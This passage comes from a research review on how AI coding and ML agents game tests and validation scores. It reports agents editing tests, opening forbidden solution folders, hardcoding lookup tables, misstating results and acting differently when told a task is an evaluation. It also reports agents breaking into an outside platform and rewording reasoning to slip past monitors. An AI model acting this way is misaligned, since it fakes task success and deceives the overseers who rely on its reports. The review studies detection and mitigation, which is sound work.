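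The agents passed by editing the tests, changing how the program compares values, making a function return different results on repeated calls, or writing special cases for the tested inputs. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes, while GPT-5 and o3 regularly used all four methods.

The next table shows what changed the pass rate on tasks with conflicting tests.

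| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions replace loose ones | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions replace loose ones | LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Strict instructions replace loose ones | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions replace loose ones | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| One submission instead of several | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 38% | 33% |
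| Option to stop and call for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a human | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The strict instructions already required agents to stop at a faulty test, but the software kept reporting failures and prompting another attempt. The new option let an agent end the run by submitting a fixed phrase. GPT-5 and o3 used it often enough to eliminate most of their violations, though their performance on the normal tasks fell slightly. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

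Hiding the tests reduced passes to almost zero. Most of the remaining passes came from code general enough to handle unexpected tests, so not every pass is gaming. But agents also solved fewer of the normal tasks when they couldn't see the tests. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. Agents could still use the other three methods.

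Newer models have not clearly improved. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) gave the impossible tasks to four more recent models (Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3), which gamed between 78% and 100% of them. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported lower rates for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of that model's system card (the safety report released with it), the model gamed 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged it, compared with 45.0% and 37.5% respectively for Claude Opus 4.6. Changing only the prompt's wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, so differences between these studies may reflect the prompts more than the models.

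### Answers within the agent's reach

Roth and colleagues gave agents 89 terminal tasks and put a folder with the reference solution and the grader's tests in each agent's workspace. Software recorded every access to those files, so nobody had to judge the agent's intentions from its messages. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent accessed the files.

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid using a possible information leak | Do not access solution or test files | Do not read this folder |
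|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |

Roth and colleagues consider the second column the most realistic, because a developer can ask an agent not to cheat but seldom knows which weakness it will find. In those runs, agents opened the files more often on longer tasks. Half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run, so agents often found the files while exploring rather than after failing for a long time. The rates are a lower bound on gaming by all methods, because the software can't detect exploits that don't touch the folder, but they also include agents that opened a file without using it.

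Agents have also gone outside their workspace for such information. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

### Long tasks

An agent can also game a suite that it cannot edit and whose grader it never sees. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run a visible suite that tests each feature separately. A held-out suite tests the same features in combination and adds no requirements. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, and a held-out test might do both in a single query. A reference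 program for each task passes both suites.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but far fewer of the held-out ones. The gap between the two pass rates grew with the size of the reference program. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines. Code size explained only about a fifth of the variation, because some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways and some large ones are easy to divide into parts.

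In the clearest case of gaming, an agent writing a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and wrote a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search software kept the lookup table because it had the higher visible score, which lowered the held-out score by at least 43 points.

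Such exploits were rare. In a more typical failure, an agent wrote a database with separate code for each kind of query. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the separate pieces of code couldn't share information about columns and tables. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between the two scores a "reward hacking gap", but accept that this agent was not deliberately cheating. An honest agent would have the same gap if it could build the parts but not make them work together.

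A gap between visible and held-out test scores can also arise without gaming, as it did with a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its development relied on a suite of more than 900 valid C programs, and Zhao and colleagues tested it only afterwards. It passed 97.8% of their visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the shortfall came from invalid programs, which it compiled instead of rejecting, and the development suite never checked for that.

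Adding visible tests helped only sometimes. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combine features, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler rose by 25 points. They suggest that richer tests help an agent that has the ability but lacks the information, and can widen the gap when the combined features are too hard for the agent to build correctly.

Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, but *ImpossibleBench* found that more capable models generally violated the specification more often. These results are compatible because a more capable model is more likely to build a database that works as a whole and is also better at getting past a contradictory test.

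### Methods that agents use when told to cheat

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, collected a wider range of exploits by telling agents to look for ways to pass the grader without solving the task as intended. They tried 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks and confirmed that agents could cheat on 331 of them, or 18%. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, later used records from this collection to train a detector. The table shows how often each method appeared in the 3,632 successful exploits. One exploit could use several methods.

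| Method | Exploits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests with no real logic | 2,243 | 62% |
| Invents the expected output | 1,071 | 29% |
| Follows the letter of the request but not its intent | 849 | 23% |
| Reads the grader's code or answers | 529 | 15% |
| Replaces system tools or libraries | 428 | 12% |
| Uses a trivial method that happens to pass | 339 | 9% |
| Tampers with inputs or shared data | 322 | 9% |
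| Adds unused code to satisfy a text check | 312 | 9% |
| Manipulates timers or scores | 236 | 6% |
| Weakens security while reporting compliance | 80 | 2% |
| Presents the exploit as legitimate | 38 | 1% |

Because the agents had instructions to cheat, these counts show what is possible and which methods are easy, but not how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Even with those instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task properly in 42% of attempts, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some of these attempts, the agent may have solved the task properly only because it found no exploit.

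Bercovich and colleagues also used the collection to test how easily a monitor can recognise gaming. They had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each record looked, with the threshold set to flag 5% of honest runs. It caught 82% of the exploits when it could read the agent's full reasoning and 44% when it saw only the actions and their results. Belenky and colleagues built a small detector that costs roughly a ten-thousandth as much per run. On the same runs, with reasoning included but open references to cheating removed, the detector caught 91% and GPT-5.4 caught 71%. A version of the detector trained without the reasoning caught only 23%.

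An agent that skips a calculation may be cheating or may have found a legitimate shortcut, and its reasoning often shows which. But reasoning is easy to reword. When another model rewrote the suspicious reasoning from 30 detected runs in neutral language and left the commands unchanged, the small detector missed seven of them. An agent can also believe its own excuse. In ImpossibleBench, Claude Opus 4.1 first wrote a correct fix that gave a new setting name priority over an outdated one. After the altered test failed, it reversed the priority and cited compatibility with older code, and the monitor accepted this explanation.

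### What training contributes

Developers train many coding models by reinforcement learning. If the reward comes from visible tests, the training reinforces any behavior that passes them. As Wahi points out, a model can learn to game the tests this way without intending to cheat.

Training is most likely to increase gaming on hard tasks, where an agent that retries until its tests pass is also most likely to game them. Suppose that training rewards every pass equally until failures disappear, and that the ratio of solving to gaming stays the same. If a model starts by solving a task in 50% of attempts and gaming its tests in 1%, gaming ends up at 2% of attempts. If the model starts by solving the task only once in a thousand attempts, gaming rises from 1% to 91%. In real training, habits also carry over between tasks, so gaming learned on hard tasks could spread to easy ones.

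Zhao and colleagues cite two measurements of how training affects gaming. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa and colleagues first trained a model on examples, 1% of which contained cheating, and this was enough to cause severe gaming during later reinforcement learning.

Training can also corrupt the tests that an agent writes for itself. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a loophole let a model replace the function that tested its solution. The model learned to write tests that agreed with its wrong answers, to print values instead of checking them, and to test only the simple cases given in the problem. To someone reading only the results, all of these look like the model passing its own tests.

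Penalising gaming during training works only on gaming that a monitor detects, and any method the monitor misses still earns the full reward. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses six toy tasks in which penalties failed to suppress gaming that the monitor could not detect. The researchers tuned the tasks to have this property, so the results show that the problem is possible but not how common it is. Anthropic reports that it is fixing and removing training tasks that reward misbehaviour, and that reducing gaming becomes harder as models advance.

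A model can also review its own work for signs of gaming. In an earlier study included with *SpecBench*, three models tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics processors and to improve solutions to ten optimisation problems. At certain points, each model reread its search history, and any warning it wrote went into later prompts. The table gives the share of runs that improved the visible score but not the held-out one.

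| When the model reviewed its search | Graphics programs | Optimisation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing at 15% of steps helped, but the benefit disappeared at 20%, which casts doubt on whether the reviews prevent gaming. Reviewing after each new best score helped with the graphics programs but made the optimisation results much worse. The measure also counts honest overfitting, which an agent looking for signs of cheating could easily miss. These results give developers little reason to rely on self-review.

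### Agents that recognise a test

A low cheating rate in an evaluation is reassuring only if agents behave the same way elsewhere. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the blogger peralice, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a set of tasks that offer agents a chance to cheat, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. On one task where Fable 5.2 cheated often, peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%.

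These results are quick and tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. They also show how hard such runs are to grade. Some runs the grader had flagged looked like false alarms until peralice compared the agent's report with its code and found that the report's numbers differed from those the code used.

Anthropic has found signs of the same sensitivity. Reviewers with access to a model's internal activity looked for cases where treating the situation as a test had shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that they found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card gives little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The audits cover more than coding, so the figures can't be used to correct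 measured rates of test gaming, but they are a reason to suspect that those rates are too low.

### Whether ambiguous instructions explain the results

Some agents may have misunderstood what they were allowed to do. Belenky and colleagues say a prompt only partly states what its author wants, so an agent can follow its wording and still produce something the author would reject. The loosest prompt in ImpossibleBench asked agents to both follow the specification and pass every test, which was impossible. Roth and colleagues say a note in their folder tells agents not to explore it, but the note they print only explains what the files are for. Many developers would want an agent to read any tests it finds. In one run where the agent was given no warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, then told the user that the file contained the full reference solution and offered to start again without it.

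If ambiguity were the main cause, clear rules should remove most of the gaming, and they did for four of the five models in the study by Roth and colleagues. Together, those four models accessed the files in 33% of runs without a warning, 18% with the request to avoid unintended solutions, and 1% when the prompt named the folder. The effect of strict instructions on GPT-5 in LiveCodeBench also supports this explanation. Much of what these experiments count as gaming might disappear if developers said plainly what is forbidden.

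The remaining cases are harder to excuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the forbidden folder in 16.3% of runs. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that a ban on reading the files did not forbid running them. GPT-5 still passed 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks under strict instructions. In another ImpossibleBench run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 repaired the code correctly, worked out that a test was wrong and confirmed this with its own script. It then reversed the test, although it had been told to leave the tests alone and stop. It did mention the edit in its final summary.

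An agent also could not easily mistake a table of stored answers for the C compiler it was asked to build. The results for Claude Fable 5.2 are similarly hard to attribute to a misunderstanding. A sentence stating only that the task measured behaviour, without specifying which solutions were acceptable, reduced its cheating from 34% to 7%. The sentence may have prompted the model to interpret the request more carefully, but if so, the model could already tell, without further explanation of the task, that the user did not want the shortcut.

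## Validation scores and hidden test scores in machine-learning agents

Agents that train machine-learning models are easier to measure than coding agents, where researchers usually have to read the code and reasoning to work out whether the agent gamed a test. Each model the agent trains gets a validation score, which guides its search, and researchers can later score the same model on hidden test data without telling the agent. One run can supply dozens of these pairs of scores. Because the scores are on a scale rather than pass or fail, they show how far the agent's own check was from the outside verdict.

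Many of these measurements use *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), which turned 75 Kaggle competitions into tasks for agents. According to *AutoMLGen* (2025), MLE-bench splits each competition's data into new training and test sets, grades entries with its own code and gives agents 24 hours. An agent wins a medal if its score would have earned one on the human leaderboard. The best agent in 2024 used OpenAI's o1-preview and won at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of competitions. Later studies often report a percentile instead, roughly the share of human entries the agent beat, because it also shows progress on tasks where no agent comes near a medal.

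### Two kinds of gap

Suppose an agent has built three models, with these invented accuracy scores:

| Model | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 88 |
| B | 92 | 89 |
| C | 94 | 87 |

The agent submits C, which has the best validation score. C scores 94 on validation and 87 on the hidden test, so its *validation-test gap* is 7 points. B scores 89 on the hidden test, so the selection gap, the loss from submitting C instead of B, is 2 points. An error that raised or lowered every validation score equally would change only the validation-test gap.

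The selection gap overstates what a better check could recover, because the best test score is partly luck. Suppose 20 models are equally good and their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The top score will be about 0.9 points above the average, so even a perfect judge of the models would appear to lose about 0.9 points. This part of the gap grows with the number of candidates.

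Toledo and colleagues measured the selection gap on MLE-bench in 2025. According to Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, they found that choosing each final entry by its test score would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points, and that long searches ended with worse results than shorter ones. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that they gained little from using more advanced search methods instead of simple ones, and that the validation-test gap could send the search in the wrong direction. The two findings may be connected, because a better search method is unlikely to help much if the score guiding it is unreliable.

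### Hidden consistent evaluation

Hambardzumyan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built their agent AIRA2 partly to find out why results got worse in long searches. In earlier systems, agents split the data, wrote the scoring code and reported the results themselves. AIRA2 replaces this with a protocol called *hidden consistent evaluation*, which splits the labelled data once, before the search begins.

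| Data | Share of labelled data | What the agent sees | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | Everything | Fitting models |
| Search | 10% | Only the resulting score | Guiding the search |
| Validation | 10% | Nothing | Choosing the final model |
| Test | Separate | Nothing | Measuring the result |

Every model uses the same split of the data, and a program in a separate container computes the scores. The drawback of this protocol is that a fifth of the labelled data is never used for training. The search is evolutionary. Eight agents work in parallel, each on its own GPU, and each tries to improve or combine one or two earlier solutions, usually high-ranking ones.

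The researchers ran the system three times on each of 30 MLE-bench competitions, using Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, and then repeated the experiment with agents that evaluated themselves. The table gives average percentiles.

| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

In their text, Hambardzumyan and colleagues put the loss somewhat lower, at 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. They also describe results without the protocol as peaking early and then declining, but the averages for these self-evaluating agents barely changed between 24 and 72 hours. Their percentile fell by half a point, while the share of runs with a medal rose from 46.5% to 47.5%. The other agents gained about 4 points over the same period.

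### Noise or memorised data

Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute such a standstill to unreliable scoring rather than to the usual explanation, overfitting, in which the search reuses the same validation data so often that it ends up with models that suit those particular cases. If each agent divides the data anew, a mediocre model can outscore a better one because it was tested on easier cases. Bugs can do even more damage. In a competition to predict whether a user would prefer one of two chatbots or call it a tie, an agent stored the three outcomes as words but set up the scoring function for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned an error of 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the model predicted. A search that relies on this score will keep ranking that model as its best.

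They tested the two explanations by choosing the final model in two ways, once by its score on the search data and once by its score on the untouched validation data. Test results kept rising with both methods, and the difference was marginal. If the search had overfitted to the search data, the first method's entries should have got worse over time, and the second method should have been clearly better. With the protocol, the selection gap was about 4 percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72.

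This comparison tests only whether the data that guided the search can also be used to make the final choice. It evidently can for up to 72 hours, when labels are hidden and a trusted program computes the scores. But both methods chose from the same pool of models, which all came from a search guided by that data, so fresh data at the end can't bring back good ideas that the search dropped.

The comparison also gives little evidence of what went wrong without the protocol. Self-evaluating agents can see their validation labels and fit models directly to them. The protocol hides those labels, so finding no memorisation under it doesn't rule out memorisation without it. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also didn't remove the safeguards one at a time, so the loss of 13 to 20 points could come from shifting data splits, faulty scoring code, agents exaggerating their results or some mixture. A run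 with fixed splits but visible labels would help to separate these causes.

The table shows that the difference was already 16.5 points after three hours. This favours their explanation, since overfitting through repeated use should start small and grow. It isn't conclusive, because eight processors can try many models in three hours.

### Selection gaps by search method

If inconsistent scoring is the main problem, an agent that always evaluates its models the same way should have a small selection gap even when it scores them itself. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) provide a rough test of this in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. A *harness* is the software around a model that organises its work, like the scaffolds in EvalAlloc. They ran the open-weight model GLM 5.2 in five arrangements for 24 hours on 29 MLE-bench competitions and let the agents report their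 own validation scores.

In the simplest arrangement, the agent worked in one long session and managed the search itself. In the others, the harness ran a series of separate sessions of up to six hours each. With "independent attempts", each session started from scratch. "Latest first" always built on the newest solution, and "best first" always built on the one with the highest validation score. "Balanced" also considered validation scores but gave less explored solutions a chance.

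| Arrangement | Percentile, chosen by validation score | Percentile, chosen by test score | Selection gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 (0.8 to 3.2) |
| Latest first | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 (1.4 to 2.9) |
| Best first | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 (1.0 to 5.1) |
| Balanced | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 (2.5 to 5.4) |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 (4.3 to 9.6) |

The best model from the independent attempts scored 71.0, almost as high as the long session's best of 71.2. Nearly all of the 5-point difference in their final results came from choosing the wrong model from the independent attempts. A small gap between the best model and the chosen one doesn't by itself show that the search was good, since "latest first" chose well from a weaker set of models.

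Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that scores from one session are comparable because the agent keeps the same validation data throughout, whereas each independent attempt splits the data its own way. If one attempt's validation cases happen to be easy enough to add 3 points to its score, its model will beat one from another attempt that is really 2 points better. Within one session, the same 3 points would be added to every model and cancel out. Brilliantov and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and name a prediction they did not test, that the gap should grow with the number of different validation methods and not with the number of models. EvalAlloc scores candidates on shared tasks for much the same reason.

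A further experiment on 14 competitions only partly fits the hypothesis. The selection gap was 2.8 points with one session, 4.0 with three long sessions running side by side, and 9.7 when the three agents could also send each other messages. Messages should have made it easier to agree on a common validation set, so either the agents didn't use them for that or something else must have gone wrong.

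They also tried three remedies on the independent attempts, with 12 hours per run.

| Remedy | Percentile, chosen by validation score | Percentile, chosen by test score | Selection gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 (3.7 to 7.4) |
| Strict instructions on validation | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 (0.9 to 7.3) |
| Common starting solution with a validation set | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 (1.1 to 2.9) |
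| Fixed validation data with hidden labels | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 (2.4 to 5.9) |

The common starting solution narrowed the gap most, but mainly by making the best model worse. None of the remedies clearly improved the final result, and Brilliantov and colleagues draw no firm conclusions from them.

The last row is surprising because its protocol is close to AIRA2's but brought no improvement. The way the score is used may explain the difference. In AIRA2, new solutions build on the highest-ranked old ones, so a false score misdirects the search for as long as it runs. Independent attempts don't use each other's scores, so a false score can only harm the final choice. A newer model may also write fewer scoring bugs. The remaining selection gap of 4.5 points is about the same size as AIRA2's, which suggests that a gap of several points is normal even with trustworthy scores. Some of that gap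 comes from luck in the best test score.

### Leaked answers

All of these figures assume that the test score is sound, but for three MLE-bench competitions, the scripts that prepare the data leave test answers among the files given to the agent. In one, agents have to find certain structures in images of kidney tissue, and the test images come with files that outline them. The benchmark's maintainers have put off repairs so that older results remain comparable. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired the three tasks for their own study, but the AIRA2 experiments include all three among their 30 competitions. An agent that used the leaked answers would do better on the test data than expected from its validation score, which could hide a real validation-test gap.

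Hiding the labels doesn't help either when the answers are public. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on 20 research tasks outside MLE-bench, where it beat the best recorded result on 11. They read the code and found that only 6 of the 11 successes were free of problems. On a set of questions about company finances, the agent had downloaded the original dataset from the internet and built a table that matched each test question to its published answer. It scored 100%, compared with a previous best of 78%. Since such a table can work equally well on search, validation and test data, the gaps between those scores would not reveal it.

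### Signed and absolute gaps

The validation-test gap can also persist when the agent has no control over the scoring. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 tasks, such as making a classifier fairer or more robust. All the agents used GPT-5.4 and had 100 steps per run. The benchmark's software edited the code, computed the validation scores and protected the scoring files. At the end, it ran a single test on the version with the best validation score.

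The results are given as normalised improvements, which for accuracy is simply the gain over the starting code, so that a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.10. Zou and colleagues define the gap in two ways:

- signed gap = validation improvement − test improvement
- absolute gap = the size of that difference, without its sign

If one run has a signed gap (validation score minus test score) of +0.04 and another has −0.04, the average signed gap is zero and the average absolute gap is 0.04. Overfitting pushes the average signed gap above zero, while random differences between the two datasets raise only the average absolute gap. Zou and colleagues report only absolute gaps, so readers can tell how inaccurate the validation scores were but not whether they were too optimistic. They also count any result below the starting point as a gain of zero. A version that gained 0.02 in validation but lost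 0.05 on the test therefore has a recorded gap of 0.02 instead of 0.07.

The average absolute gap was between 0.025 and 0.045 for the six agents, or 13% to 30% of their average test improvement. It mattered most on the harder tasks, which Zou and colleagues defined as those where the agents' changes produced gains less readily. Autoresearch, which keeps any change that raises the validation score and discards all others, improved by an average of 0.349 on the nine easier tasks, with a gap of 0.044. On the nine harder ones, it improved by only 0.035, with a gap of 0.023, two-thirds as large as the improvement. This rule also keeps changes that raised the score by luck, and they make up a larger share of the kept changes when real gains are rare.

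The software scored only one version per run on the test data, so the selection gap is unknown. An earlier version might have done better.

### Why limited feedback protects a holdout set

Statisticians worried about reusing held-out data long before agents began using it to search for better models. Suppose a competition has 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a participant submits 100 sets of random guesses and gets an exact score for each. Most sets will score slightly above or below 50%. The participant reverses the guesses in every set that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote across all 100 sets. This vote will be right on about 60% of the 1,000 cases but only 50% of new ones, because the participant has used the scores to infer some of the answers without learning anything about the task.

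Competition organisers tried to prevent this by rounding the scores or limiting the number of submissions, with little theory to guide them. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a rule with a proven guarantee. The rule keeps a record of the participant's best score. If a new submission beats the record by more than a set margin, the participant sees the new score, rounded. Otherwise, the record doesn't change and the participant learns only that the submission didn't beat it by enough. Even without a margin, only about five in a hundred random submissions would set a new record on average, so the attack gets very little information. Participants making real progress still see every substantial gain.

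The Ladder's protection weakens if participants can open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that when one participant has M accounts, keeping the Ladder's error below ε takes a number of test cases proportional to M ÷ ε³, ignoring slowly growing factors. Ten accounts therefore need ten times as many test cases as one, and halving the error takes eight times as many. Agents that share their findings but query the same validation data separately are like one participant with many accounts.

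### Counting what the agent could have learned

The reason limited feedback works is easiest to see by counting. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, apply a standard argument to research agents:

1. Take one model, fixed before anyone looks at the n validation cases. The probability that its validation accuracy differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²).
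2. Take a list of M models, also fixed in advance. The probability that any of them is off by more than ε is at most M times as large.
3. Set this probability to δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list satisfies

error ≤ √(ln(2M ÷ δ) ÷ 2n)

The bound covers every model on the list, so it holds however the agent searches. The error depends on the logarithm of the number of models the agent could have chosen based on the validation data, so even a long list adds little error if there are enough cases.

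Bertran and colleagues use a version of the Ladder that tells the agent after each submission only whether the model beat the previous best. The validation data can then affect the agent's choices only through which submissions were improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so seven improvements among 50 submissions can occur in about 14 million patterns. On 5,000 validation cases, the bound allows an error of 4.7 percentage points for the seventh improvement, compared with 2.4 for the first. Exact scores could produce far more patterns, because each of the 50 scores could take any of 5,001 values, and the same formula would allow an error of about 21 points.

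Bertran and colleagues ran Claude Opus on eight tasks, from census data and image recognition to training a small language model. On all eight, agents with one-bit feedback did at least as well on fresh data as agents that saw exact scores. The agents seem to have needed to know only that one approach was better than another. On the five classification tasks, where the guarantee applies, validation and fresh accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, within a tighter version of the bound.

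### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

The same counting argument applies to an agent's findings. If they fit into a short message, the message can't carry much information about individual validation cases. Bertran and colleagues propose that this is why reusing benchmarks has done so little harm in machine learning. When other researchers built new test sets for two widely used image collections, accuracy dropped, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over to the new ones. Roelofs and colleagues likewise found little overfitting in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions.

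For a message of at most B tokens from a vocabulary of V, the number of possible messages is at most V^(B+1), which gives

error ≤ √(((B + 1) × ln V + ln(2 ÷ δ)) ÷ 2n)

With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 validation cases, the bound is about 20 percentage points. With 50,000 cases it is still about 6. Bertran and colleagues accept that the bound is loose, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, including nonsense. If only a million messages were plausible and someone had listed them in advance, the bound for 5,000 cases would be about 4 points. No one has yet worked out how to make such a list, so the argument rests mostly on experiments.

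In these experiments, one agent, the explorer, searched for a good model using exact validation scores. Another copy of Claude read its records and summarised the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third, the reproducer, received only this summary, the training data and some starting code. For a language model with about 30 changes from the usual settings, the summary listed settings such as the number of layers, the optimiser and the batch size. Results held up when the summary was cut to 16 tokens but got sharply worse at 8.

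The researchers repeated this each time an explorer set a new best score, 41 times in all. With a 32-token summary, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result or beat it in 38 cases. With an empty summary, it only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the short summaries did convey the explorer's later improvements. But the 5% margin is wide. If it is relative to accuracy, a reproducer at 86% counts as matching an explorer at 90%, so an explorer could have gained a point or two from lucky choices without this test detecting it.

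Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the theory fail. They gave explorers full access to the validation cases and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. Many explorers trained on the validation cases. For 38 of the 102 new best scores, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. Reproducers given summaries of up to 128 tokens fell short of the explorer in all 38 of these, but in only 6 of the other 64.

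This is an impressive way to detect cheating, and a developer could use it without new test data. It is weaker support for the theory that keeping descriptions short prevents overfitting. The reproducers had no validation cases to train on, so they would probably have failed even with a thousand-token summary, unless it listed the answers. A harder test would use an explorer that never sees the cases but makes thousands of small choices based on exact scores, such as which random seed to keep. The explorer's advantage would be mostly luck, and the theory predicts that a short summary could not pass it on.

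The small gaps in these experiments are compatible with the larger ones on MLE-bench. The small gaps are in percentage points of accuracy, while those on MLE-bench are in leaderboard places. Where many entries have nearly the same score, losing half a point of accuracy can put an entry behind a large share of the field. The conditions also differed. In the ordinary runs, Bertran and colleagues kept the validation cases out of the agents' workspace and computed every score themselves, much as AIRA2's protocol does. Their results therefore apply to agents that repeatedly query a sound validation score, but not to agents that also write the scoring code.

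## What agents do with green and red results in recorded work

A coding agent usually has only its own tests to go on, unlike a research agent with a protected validation score. Session records show what the coding agent does after those tests pass or fail. The most detailed records come from *FeatureArc*, a benchmark by researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent. In each of its 73 tasks, an agent builds a feature of an open-source project and then extends it, and the tasks have 263 stages in all. In one task, the agent writes a function that launches a run, then one that also waits for the result, and then adds file input.

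Ten agents worked through every task. Each task was one continuous session, so the agents, unlike those in BOBA-Bench, remembered their earlier stages. After each stage, hidden tests checked both the new and the old behaviour, but the agent never learned the result and continued from its existing code. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the features worked as a whole at the end. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best final result, at 49.3%.

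Three language models labelled, by majority vote, what the agents did in each stage. One of the researchers labelled 180 stages without seeing the models' answers and agreed with 89% to 97% of their labels for how agents tested and why they stopped. One of the three labelling models, Tencent's Hunyuan 4 Preview, was also among the ten agents.

### Green endings

The table sorts the stages by the result of the agent's last test run. The third row follows from the other figures.

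| Last result of the agent's own tests | Share of stages | Passed the hidden tests for new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 73.8% | 52.7% |
| Red | 14.0% | 45.2% |
| No tests or no clear result | 12.2% | about 43% |
| All stages | 100% | 50.4% |

A green ending raised the probability of success only from 50.4% to 52.7%. About 77% of correct stages ended green, but so did about 70% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. In BOBA-Bench the ratio was about 1.04. Differences in difficulty between stages don't explain the weak link. Among agents on the same stage, those that ended green passed 52.9% of the time and those that ended red passed 47.9% of the time.

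After a failed stage, only 24.5% of the stages that ended green passed, compared with 22.6% of all such stages. The likelihood ratio was again about 1.1, so the tests were no less informative after a failure. After a passed stage, 71.3% of the stages that ended green passed, compared with 70.2% of all such stages. The chance that a green result was right therefore depended heavily on whether the previous stage had passed, which the agent didn't know. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier mistake. It noticed in 50 stages and repaired the mistake in 34 of them.

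The records aren't enough to determine how much of the drop from 70.2% to 22.6% the earlier mistake caused. Agents that fail one stage tend to be weaker and may fail the next for the same reason. Comparing agents on the same stage controls for difficulty but not ability, and still shows a drop from 72.6% to 29.0%. Of the failures in later stages, 72.9% are labeled as at least partly due to an inherited fault.

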